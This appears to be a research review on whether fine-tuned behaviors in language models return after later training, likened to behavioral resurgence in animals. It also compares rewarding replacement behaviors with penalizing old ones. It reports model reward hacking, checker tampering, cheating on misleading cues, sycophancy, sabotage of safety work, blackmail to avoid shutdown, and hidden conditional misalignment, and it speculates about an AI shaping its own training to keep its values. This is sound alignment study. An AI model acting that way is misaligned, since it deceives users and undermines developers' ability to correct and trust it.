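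The theorem does not require D₃ to contain the old behavior, so it predicts that even neutral training will undo fine-tuning. But the theorem describes a model that has learned all three datasets together. Real models learn them one after another, and recent training usually has far more influence than its share of the data would suggest. Otherwise, a few thousand examples could not have changed the pretrained model's behavior. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

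### Retraining on the old behavior

The experiments in the same paper test a narrower claim than the theorem. In one of them, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy of each model after every third of the training data. They then trained the copies on one another's answers to new questions. The training loss was lower when a later copy learned an earlier copy's answers than when the earlier copy learned the later one's. This held in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies.

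Ji and colleagues conclude that it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier state than forward toward a later one. But some of the differences in loss were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if earlier copies of the model wrote more uniform answers, any model would have reached a lower loss on them.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers to users. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models' scores fell quickly after a small amount of this reverse training and then leveled off. Models given more of the initial training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster. Among models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in larger models. It was also faster in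 models pretrained on more text.

These are cases of reacquisition, because the experimenters later trained the models on the same behavior whose return they measured. A model trained on negative reviews will learn to write them whether or not it is elastic, and part of the faster fall may reflect a higher starting point.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the same quick reversal in newer models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, using 8,192 examples per stage. Safety quickly returned to its starting level no matter how long the safe training had lasted. When they reversed the order, training models on harmful advice and then on good advice, the harmful conduct disappeared within a few training steps. Fine-tuning toward bad conduct was therefore also easy to undo, which is evidence against any special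 resistance to good conduct.

### What remains when the behavior looks the same

A model can retain traces of earlier training even after its score returns to the original level. To test for such traces, Huang and colleagues added a further stage. They trained models on harmful advice for up to 1,024 steps, then on good advice until the rate of harmful answers was back near the original level, and finally on harmful advice again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models learned to give harmful answers in the last one. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with safe answers and with positive or negative film reviews.

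This is reacquisition with savings, like the faster relearning of a lever press that once produced a drug. As a control, all the models started the last stage with nearly the same score. For safety and film reviews, Huang and colleagues allowed a difference of less than half a percentage point from the original score. For harmful advice, they allowed up to three points because they had only 44 test prompts. They therefore could not tell from a model's behavior before retraining how quickly it would relearn.

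They also measured the traces directly by calculating the probability each model assigned to the text from its first round of training. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability of a token in the safe answers was −1.376 before any of this training. After 1,024 steps of safe training and then enough unsafe training to cancel its effect on the safety score, the average was −1.041. The difference of 0.335 means the typical token was still about 40% more probable than at the start.

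Part of that difference may have little to do with safety. Training on answers from one source also teaches a model their style, and positive and negative film reviews share much of their vocabulary. In the film-review run that began with positive reviews, the log-probability rose from −3.000 to −2.893 with 128 steps of initial training, and only to −2.874 with 1,024. A model trained only on the negative reviews would show how much of the first rise came from learning about reviews in general. The further rise with longer training is better evidence of a trace, and it appeared in all three runs for safety and for both kinds of review. The results for harmful advice were noisier.

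These traces could make an old behavior easier to teach again. They do not show that it would come back without further teaching.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that developers had already trained to refuse dangerous requests. They used Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, with none of the answers harmful, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

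The researchers calculated the size of the gradient for each example in Dolly, a measure of how strongly the example would change the model's weights. They then compared training on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients and 3,000 chosen at random.

| Later training | Harmful requests that succeeded, Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful requests that succeeded, LLaMA-3.1-8B |
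|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random examples | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were often tasks with very short answers, which conflicted with the models' tendency to write at length. Training on these examples also moved the models' output probabilities closer to those of the pretrained models than training on medium-gradient examples did. So the change was at least partly a return toward the pretrained models, as the compression argument predicts.

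It is less clear that the later training was neutral. Dolly contains no examples of answering dangerous requests, but all 15,000 of its examples show a model doing what a user asks. If the old behavior is "answering whatever the user asks", Dolly trains it directly. Bach and colleagues put Dolly first in a longer sequence of tasks to reduce excessive refusals.

That sequence continued with school mathematics, medical multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension. With ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 36.7% of harmful requests succeeded against Qwen-2.5-7B over the four stages, 44.2% against LLaMA-3.1-8B and 16.6% against Qwen3-4B. Training only on examples with medium gradients reduced these averages to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%. Limiting the size of each update lowered the rate for Qwen-2.5-7B only to 31.2%, so large updates alone don't explain the loss of refusals.

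Bach and colleagues also tried penalizing departures from the aligned model, in effect using it as the reference model. The rates were 33.5%, 43.6% and 17.8%, hardly different from those without the penalty. Such a penalty can in theory preserve a new behavior, but this one may have done little to control answers to dangerous requests because it was computed on mathematics and medical questions.

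### A force that does not depend on the new data

Huang and colleagues offer an explanation of why unrelated training might undo fine-tuning. They define a score S, the probability that the model produces an output of the desired kind, and derive how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. In the simplest case, the model produces a single token, and learning about one token does not carry over to others:

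ΔS = ηS(1 − S)[(q⁺ − q⁻)·p − S Σ(q⁺ᵢ)² + (1 − S) Σ(q⁻ᵢ)²]

Here η is the learning rate and p gives the probability of each token in the training data. q⁺ gives the model's probability of each desired token, given that it produces a desired one, and q⁻ does the same for undesired tokens. The term with p, the "driving force", is positive when the data look more like the model's desired outputs than its undesired ones. The remaining terms are the "rebound force", which depends only on the model's current outputs.

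The sums of squares measure how narrow those outputs are. If the model always refuses with the same token, Σ(q⁺ᵢ)² is 1. If it chooses equally among ten refusal tokens, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Suppose S is 95% and the undesired outputs are also spread evenly over ten tokens. For the model with one refusal, the rebound force is then −0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.945. For the model with ten, it is −0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.09. With data that favor neither kind of output, the model with one refusal should lose it about ten times as fast.

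Huang and colleagues tested this prediction by training models on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. The narrowest set repeated a single sentence of refusal, and the most varied used ten styles, including poetic and witty ones. They then trained the models either on unsafe answers or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions unrelated to safety. Safety declined in both cases, and at the same level of safety, it declined faster in the models with narrower training.

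The Alpaca result is one of the closest to resurgence in a language model, but it has the same weakness as the Dolly result, and a second one. All the models had trained on Alpaca as a warm-up immediately before they learned to give safe answers, so the supposedly neutral stage repeated that earlier training.

The formula is also a reason to include an inactive control. In the simple case, the rebound force lowers whatever the model currently favors, and the equation doesn't include the pretrained model. It treats all undesired outputs alike, whether or not earlier training taught them. The full theory includes similarities between examples, which could carry information about the model's past, but Huang and colleagues say these quantities can't be measured directly in large models. Without an inactive control, a decline in refusals could be the return of an old behavior or a general weakening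 of recent training.

### The closest test so far

No published experiment appears to have put a language model through all three phases with the controls that animal researchers use. The closest is in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where the researchers instilled an unwanted behavior, suppressed it, and then trained the models on unrelated material.

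The behavior was a form of cheating in which a model followed a cue to the wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. The cue might be a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed that answer. He and colleagues trained models on 2,000 examples, most of which followed such a cue. They counted how often a model switched to the wrong answer when the cue was present, on questions it could answer correctly without the cue.

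They then compared several ways of suppressing the cheating. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 questions with cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. GRPO rewarded right answers and penalized planted ones. A variant they call PEARL also gave the model the opening of a cheating answer and rewarded it for recovering. Finally, they trained each model on 6,000 examples of reasoning unrelated to the cues.

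| Model and suppression method | Cheating before suppression | After suppression | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, supervised | 70.3% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO | 70.3% | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL | 70.3% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 71.9% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 71.9% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, PEARL | 71.9% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

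In GPT-OSS-20B, cheating roughly doubled after every method, although nobody had trained the model on cheating again. This looks like resurgence, but the rise was small. Supervised fine-tuning had removed 64 percentage points of cheating, and only about 5 came back, a rise from 5.9% to 11.1%. The measure used only those of the 200 test questions that the model could answer without the cue, so this rise amounts to about five more questions. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which makes it more reliable than a single test. Still, two measurements of the original GPT-OSS-20B on the same questions differed by more than this rise, with cheating rates of 26.1% and 32.6%.

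The model followed misleading cues about a quarter of the time before anyone taught it to, so an increase to 11% or 12% could also be a partial return to its natural tendency, with no contribution from the cheating that He and colleagues trained into it. To separate the two explanations, they would need a model that had gone through suppression and unrelated training without being taught to cheat.

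GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B. It left the model cheating on 74.8% of the relevant questions, and the model's accuracy on questions without cues had fallen to 25.1%. After the unrelated reasoning training, the model cheated on 5.2% and its accuracy had doubled. The data for that training was supposed to be neutral, but it removed most of the cheating, presumably by teaching the model to work out its answers. The same effect could have hidden a return of cheating in the other Qwen3-4B models.

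He and colleagues also tested a broader kind of misconduct. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure computer code, after which it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This behavior did not return during the unrelated training. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 3.62% to 0.88% after supervised suppression and stayed below 1% after the other methods.

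Retraining the suppressed GPT-OSS-20B models on 2,000 cheating examples raised the cheating rate to 35.5% after supervised suppression, 36.3% after GRPO and 21.8% after PEARL. A similar number of examples had originally raised it from about 26% to 70%. If the training settings were comparable, the models relearned cheating more slowly than they had first learned it. This need not conflict with the faster relearning that Huang and colleagues found, because their models had returned to their original score before relearning began. The suppressed models started well below their original cheating rate and were still affected by the training against cheating.

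### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, may be an example of resurgence outside the laboratory. OpenAI released the update in late April and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed their ideas too readily. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

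In resurgence terms, sycophancy would be the target behavior and candid answers the alternative. Diluting the reward for candor worsened conditions for the alternative without ending its reward, much as a therapist thins a reinforcement schedule, and sycophancy then increased. If earlier training had rewarded sycophancy and later training had suppressed it, this increase would fit the broad definition of resurgence.

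But OpenAI also acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. In that case, the update rewarded sycophancy directly, and its return was reacquisition. Made-up numbers show how both processes can occur at once. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer one point more than a flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer two points more. If the primary signal counts for 60% of the total and user ratings for 40%, candor's lead from the primary signal shrinks from 1 point to 0.6, while flattery gains 0.8 from the ratings and leads by 0.2 overall.

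In this example, diluting the primary signal would not by itself have made flattery earn more reward than the alternative. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by repeating the update with the user ratings replaced by a signal that has the same share of the total reward but favors neither kind of answer. If sycophancy still rose, the weaker primary signal would be the cause. The simpler explanation is that the user ratings rewarded sycophancy directly, and nothing in OpenAI's account rules it out.

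### How to run a faithful test

A proper experiment could use habits that are harmless and easy to count. For example, a model answering questions about travel might end an answer with a proverb, a question to the user or a historical fact. One ending would be the target, another the alternative, and the third the inactive control behavior. Experimenters should choose endings that the original model produces about equally often and swap their roles between training runs, in case one is easier to learn.

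In Phase 1, the experimenters would reward the target until the model used it in most answers. In Phase 2, they would split copies of the model into groups and give each group a different treatment.

| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | Target rewarded | Target penalized | Neutral |
| Replacement only | Target rewarded | Alternative rewarded, target earns nothing | Neutral |
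| Combined | Target rewarded | Alternative rewarded, target penalized | Neutral |
| Continued reward | Target rewarded | Alternative rewarded, target earns nothing | Neutral, but alternative still rewarded |
| No history | No ending rewarded | Alternative rewarded, target earns nothing | Neutral |

The group with continued reward would show how much the target increases from continued training alone. The group with no history would show how much of the return reflects the model's original tendencies, a comparison missing from the cheating experiment. A group with plain extinction is harder to include, because GRPO would leave the model unchanged if no ending earned a reward.

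For the same reason, the experimenters can't remove all rewards in Phase 3, as experimenters do with rats. They could instead keep asking travel questions and reward only accuracy, however the answer ends. The model would keep learning in the same situation, but the alternative would no longer earn extra reward. This resembles giving a pigeon food regardless of what it does, which can itself prevent resurgence. A second version of Phase 3 should therefore train the model on an unrelated task.

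Neither version would automatically be neutral. An answer that happens to end with a proverb may also be accurate, and the reward for accuracy would then reinforce the proverb. The experimenters would have to record every such case and check that answers with the target did not receive more reward on average than answers without it. They should also run Phase 3 without a penalty for departing from a reference model, or use the model from the end of Phase 2 as the reference, so that the penalty can't bring back the target by itself.

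The groups should enter Phase 3 with similar rates of the target behavior. Otherwise, a treatment that suppressed the behavior poorly could appear to prevent its return, as lean schedules sometimes do with rats. Where the rates can't be matched, the report should give both the size of the increase and the final rate.

The experimenters would also need many answers from the model, because a well-suppressed behavior is rare. An 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 answers before the change and 2,300 after it, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would also need several independent training runs, because all the answers from one model reflect the same chance events in its training. The experimenters would need to test often during Phase 3, because resurgence in animals is usually temporary and a single test at the end could miss it.

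The result would count as resurgence if the target increased more in the replacement-only group than in either the continued-reward group or the no-history group. The target would also have to increase more than the inactive ending in the same models.

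## Rewarding a replacement or penalizing the old behavior in AI training

Developers can't wait for a full three-phase experiment before choosing between penalizing the old behavior and rewarding a replacement. Outside the research on resurgence, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues for replacement in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, a short post about what an AI would learn from each kind of training.

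### Why a positive value might last longer

Turner's argument uses shard theory, which describes a learner's values as many separate influences on its behavior, called shards. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research program, explains that reward builds up each shard and particular situations activate it. The overview also states that the program will probably fail.

Turner's example of a positive value is a baby's liking for juice. The baby first learns to drink juice that is in front of her. Later, she happens to turn around, sees some and drinks it, and the reward strengthens the turning as well as the drinking. Later still, she wanders until she is near juice, and learns to go where it is. Each new habit takes her where her older habits work, and the juice at the end strengthens all of them. Eventually she can plan ahead to get juice.

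Turner expects a prohibition to stay simple while an AI's other values become more sophisticated. Suppose developers penalize an AI whenever it kills someone in a simulation, and it learns the rule "if about to kill someone, don't". Following the rule avoids a penalty, which may strengthen the rule a little, but the rule gives the AI no reason to get into another situation where it applies. If the AI also wants to make paperclips, the rule is an obstacle. The AI might weaken it through a plan that never activates the rule because it never looks like a plan to kill. Turner therefore recommends training an AI to protect people instead. He presents all this as guesses and intuitions, without a derivation or an experiment.

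### Whether rewards and penalties really differ

A commenter on the post, tailcalled, argued that learning depends on how much the learner's choices affect its reward. A baby near some juice can walk over to it or not, and only walking over gets it the juice. Most of the time, an AI will kill nobody whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. But a positive value can have the same problem. A baby who always carries a juice dispenser has nothing more to learn about finding juice, and neither does a baby in a desert with no juice.

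Under the policy gradient rule, rewarding an AI for protecting people teaches it very little once it already does so 99% of the time. Suppose a learner chooses a good option with probability p and earns 1, and otherwise earns 0. The good option's logit then rises by an average of ηp(1 − p) per choice, where η is the learning rate and p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. The average rise is 0.25η at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01η at p = 0.99.

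Another commenter compared juice with moldy food, since avoiding moldy food can also take several steps, such as throwing out leftovers and buying fresh ingredients. The commenter suggested that juice encourages more planning because it is rare, whereas not eating moldy food is easy. If so, a rule against killing could become sophisticated in a world where it was easy to kill people by accident. Turner agreed that the rule would become more sophisticated there, but felt that some difference remained, because the rule would not favor actions that led to further chances to follow it. He said he couldn't quite articulate the difference.

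GRPO scores each output relative to its group, so if a model produces only the old behavior and its replacement, rewarding the replacement and penalizing the old behavior give identical advantages. This partly supports a further objection, that a choice depends only on the difference between the options, so it shouldn't matter which method developers use. The method does matter when the model also produces other outputs. The table gives the advantages in a group of four answers: one with the old behavior, one with the replacement, and two harmless answers of other kinds. Each reward or penalty is one point.

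| Answer | Replacement rewarded | Old behavior penalized | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old behavior | −0.58 | −1.73 | −1.41 |
| Replacement | +1.73 | +0.58 | +1.41 |
| Each other answer | −0.58 | +0.58 | 0 |

Developers need to both reward the replacement and penalize the old behavior if they want training to treat the old behavior, the replacement, and other harmless answers differently. A reward alone discourages the old behavior no more than it discourages those other answers, and a penalty alone encourages the replacement no more than it encourages them.

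The commenter who raised this objection also suggested a defense of Turner's view: an agent has a reason to seek out a choice it can gain from, and to stay away from one where it can only avoid a loss. One reply was that this describes an agent that has already learned the best possible policy, and that rewards and penalties may strengthen different tendencies while it is still learning. The suggestion also creates a problem for Turner's proposal, because an agent rewarded for each person it protects benefits when people are in danger.

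### Whether a self-strengthening value would escape resurgence

In animals, a replacement behavior persists as long as it is rewarded. Turner's juice habit also depends on continued reward, because the reward comes from the juice and not from the habit itself. If juice stopped being rewarding, a baby who was good at finding it would learn this sooner. Under the value-learning rule with a learning rate of 0.1, an option keeps 81% of its value after two unrewarded tries but only 12% after 20. A value that leads a learner into the situations where it was rewarded should therefore extinguish faster once the reward ends.

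Penalizing the old behavior may have a longer-lasting effect than rewarding a replacement, because a learner that avoids the behavior, like Prasad's simulated agents, never finds out that the penalty has ended. This protection is fragile, though, as Nall and Shahan's rats returned to a punished lever when the shock ended and they lost their other source of food at the same time.

A self-strengthening value would need a continuing source of reward, or some influence over its own training, to avoid resurgence. A person's kindness may keep being rewarded in everyday life because it earns friendship. A language model usually depends on its developers for reward. Once they switch to training it in mathematics, it can't reward its own protectiveness, however protective it has become, and it doesn't normally choose what it trains on.

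More speculatively, an AI might preserve its values by influencing its own training. *Shard Theory* gives the example of people who avoid heroin because they foresee that it would change what they want. An AI that understood its training might similarly avoid experiences that would weaken its values. This could preserve good values without further reward from developers, but it could equally preserve bad ones and make them harder to correct.

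Some training methods already let a model's own outputs shape what it learns. One is consistency training, which encourages a model to give similar answers to related questions, usually without outside labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven versions on 108 models that researchers had trained to misbehave in various ways. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but it increased sycophancy. Sycophancy is arguably a positive value in Turner's sense, because it aims at something, namely the user's approval. A value that strengthens itself is therefore not necessarily one the developers want.

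### Learning only from right or only from wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues compared reward and penalty most directly, in the mathematics experiment that showed how penalties redistribute probability. They trained two Qwen models on 7,500 problems, with eight answers to each problem per round. Some runs only made correct answers more likely, and others only made wrong answers less likely.

The researchers measured both the accuracy of a model's first answer and how many problems it solved at least once in k tries. Training that only rewarded correct answers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate on the first try, but with more than eight tries, it solved fewer problems than it had before training. Training that only penalized wrong answers did not cause this drop, and with 256 tries the model solved at least as many problems as before training.

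The contrast was greater for Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. Penalizing wrong answers raised its first-try accuracy to 94.0%, level with GRPO at 93.9%, while rewarding correct answers did not improve it. Rewarding one answer takes probability from every other answer, including other good ones, whereas penalizing an answer leaves the model's other answers largely intact.

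That variety might also make good conduct last longer. Huang and colleagues found that later training eroded models' safety faster when the models had been trained on refusals in a single wording than when the refusals varied. If the same holds for reinforcement learning, a replacement taught by rewarding one narrow response would be less durable than a varied one. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and variety but did not test whether either lasted through further training.

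Mathematics is also well suited to penalties, because the models could already produce correct answers and only needed to produce fewer wrong ones. A penalty doesn't teach a model a good alternative if it can't already produce one.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that training on good examples did not significantly reduce the probability of plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Training on negative examples did, and those that were nearly right had the greatest effect. By analogy, rewarding a replacement could leave behaviors similar to the old one almost as likely as before.

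Penalties, however, cover only the behaviors someone has thought to penalize. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that looks for patterns a model repeats to score well with its reward model and adds a penalty for each. In a clinical counseling task, some common patterns became much rarer after a penalty. Others persisted, so the list of penalties kept growing. One kind of reply kept becoming more common until a penalty explicitly covered it. Repeated patterns also appeared in the model's reasoning, which most reward models do not score.

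### Demonstrating and rewarding better conduct

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but its misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. A dataset a tenth the size, in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant advised them, worked equally well.

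These results fit Turner's suggestion that a model should learn what to care about as well as what to avoid. But all the groups learned from demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't compare demonstrations with penalties.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that gains from documents about Claude's intended character lasted through later reinforcement learning. That training used tasks targeting harmlessness, so it still rewarded the wanted behavior. In a resurgence experiment, this would correspond to the group whose alternative response is still reinforced in Phase 3.

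The new conduct eroded when later training didn't support it. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, started with two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misconduct. They continued training both on ordinary questions that the original model had answered. At its lowest point, the version trained only on sample responses had lost 88% of its improvement, while the version first trained on documents about the philosophy had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and neither version had been trained with penalties.

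Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded good conduct directly in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary training tasks with difficult conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, so the gains came from the reward rather than the conversations.

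They then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection. Training on bad advice also tests resistance to reacquisition rather than resurgence. The reward criteria listed both good conduct and failures to avoid, so the study is better evidence for combining rewards for a replacement with penalties for the old behavior than for rewarding a replacement alone.

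The closest thing to a comparison after further training is He and colleagues' cheating experiment, in which GPT-OSS-20B returned to cheating by about the same small amount after demonstrations as after GRPO. But GRPO had also rewarded right answers, so we can't tell from this result what penalties alone would do. In its account of using Claude to automate research on alignment failures, Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

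### What safety training left in place

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, looked at what happens when training accidentally rewards misconduct. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the researchers taught models facts about reward hacks and then trained them on tasks with exploitable flaws. The models learned to exploit the flaws, and at about the same point began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

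*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues still found some of this misconduct in particular contexts after later training on human feedback. Inoculation prompting worked better, substantially reducing the wider misconduct. In this technique, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Exploiting a flaw is then compatible with being a well-behaved assistant, so learning to do it is less likely to make the model misbehave in general.

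Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave broadly, and then, to counter this, on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterward, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a prompt asked it to format its answers like code, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

Mixing good and bad examples in the same training set hid more of the misalignment. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions but reached 22.3% with the coding prompt. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained with an instruction to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the test included the same instruction, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had been trained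 on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own.

These returns are closer to renewal than to resurgence, because the context changed and no reward had just ended. They still matter for the choice between reward and penalty, because a replacement that developers reward only in ordinary conversation may not replace the old behavior anywhere else.

### Lessons for training

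Research on resurgence suggests that AI developers should keep rewarding the replacement, reduce its reward gradually, include periods in which neither behavior is rewarded, and avoid strengthening the unwanted behavior in the first place. The evidence for these four practices is uneven.

Animal data, a derivation and, indirectly, model experiments support continuing to reward the replacement. Animals and people mostly stay with an alternative behavior while it is still rewarded. In language models, good conduct lasted when Kutasov and colleagues continued to reward it and declined when de la Fuente and Conmy did not, although the two studies differed in many other ways. The derivation with a reference model suggests how much reward is necessary. In the earlier example, where the reference model showed the old behavior 80% of the time and β was 0.1, keeping the old behavior down to 1% takes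 a reward of 0.1 × ln(4 × 99), or about 0.6 points, so developers could cut the original reward of 1 by 40%, but not by much more.

Occasional refresher training might be enough to maintain the replacement behavior, since Huang and colleagues found that models relearned safe conduct much faster than they had first learned it. Once developers stop training a model altogether, they no longer need to reward the replacement.

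The evidence for gradually reducing the replacement's reward comes almost entirely from animals, and even in those studies some of the old behavior came back during the reduction. The derivations give this method little support. With a reference model, the final rate of the old behavior depends on the final reward, however slowly developers approach it. In GRPO, shrinking a reward may have no effect. If the replacement's reward falls from 1 to 0.1 and nothing else earns reward, the average and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so every advantage stays the same. The 40% figure above therefore assumes that training doesn't rescale rewards in this way. Making the reward less frequent, or adding it to other rewards, could have a different effect, but no model experiment seems to have tested a gradual reduction.

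On/off training works well in rats, but it probably doesn't carry over directly to language models. A rat notices that the food has stopped and can learn what that means. A language model usually doesn't see its reward, which changes the weights without appearing in the text. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a period in which no answer is rewarded. Developers would have to tell the model in its prompt that neither behavior will be rewarded, or train it on something else during the off periods.

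de la Fuente and Conmy tried something like the latter. They mixed ordinary questions, answered by the model itself, into its alignment training from the start. The model kept its good conduct and recovered most of the scientific knowledge that alignment training had cost it. When they added the same questions only afterwards, the good conduct weakened. Mixing also helped the conduct survive later training. But the examples of good conduct continued throughout the mixed training, so this supports continued reward at least as much as it supports off periods.

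Preventing the unwanted behavior from gaining strength has the best support from model experiments. It also fits the animal data, since longer training in Phase 1 led to more resurgence in rats. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or cheat on by tampering with the program that checked the answer. When the models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two of eight learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, including 1.2% that were cheats the automatic check had missed.

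After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, some of them began to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles. Llama3.1-8B stayed honest. Cheating earned reward throughout the final stage, so this isn't resurgence. The result does show that a small amount of early training can determine which behavior later rewards strengthen, even when its effect isn't visible in the model's behavior beforehand.

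Much of what a model learns early on comes from pretraining, where developers have less control over the details. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models that saw good and bad examples in different arrangements during pretraining. Fine-tuning on good examples alone brought misaligned output close to zero in all of them, but the models still differed, depending on their pretraining, when given prompts designed to elicit such output.

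### When penalties are worth adding

Prevention isn't always possible, and some behaviors are too harmful to counter only by rewarding a replacement. Rewarding a model for giving good medical advice doesn't single out the rare answer that could kill someone. A penalty can target that answer without also discouraging harmless ones, as the group of four answers illustrated.

Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers while giving more weight to penalties for wrong ones worked better than using either alone, and consistently improved the models' results over repeated tries. It is unknown whether the same mixture would make good conduct last longer. In most animal and human experiments, punishing the target behavior while rewarding an alternative suppressed the target behavior faster but did not reduce its later return.

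Penalties also become less useful as the old behavior becomes rarer. If a model shows it once in 5,000 answers, only about one in 600 groups of eight answers contains an example, and the other groups provide nothing to penalize. Developers can prompt the model in ways that bring the behavior out, or start an answer badly and reward the model for recovering, as He and colleagues did with PEARL.

A badly aimed penalty can bring the old behavior back by punishing the replacement. The risk grows with the number of penalties, especially if another model writes them. Before adding a penalty, developers can test it on a sample of answers that show the replacement and count how many it would penalize.
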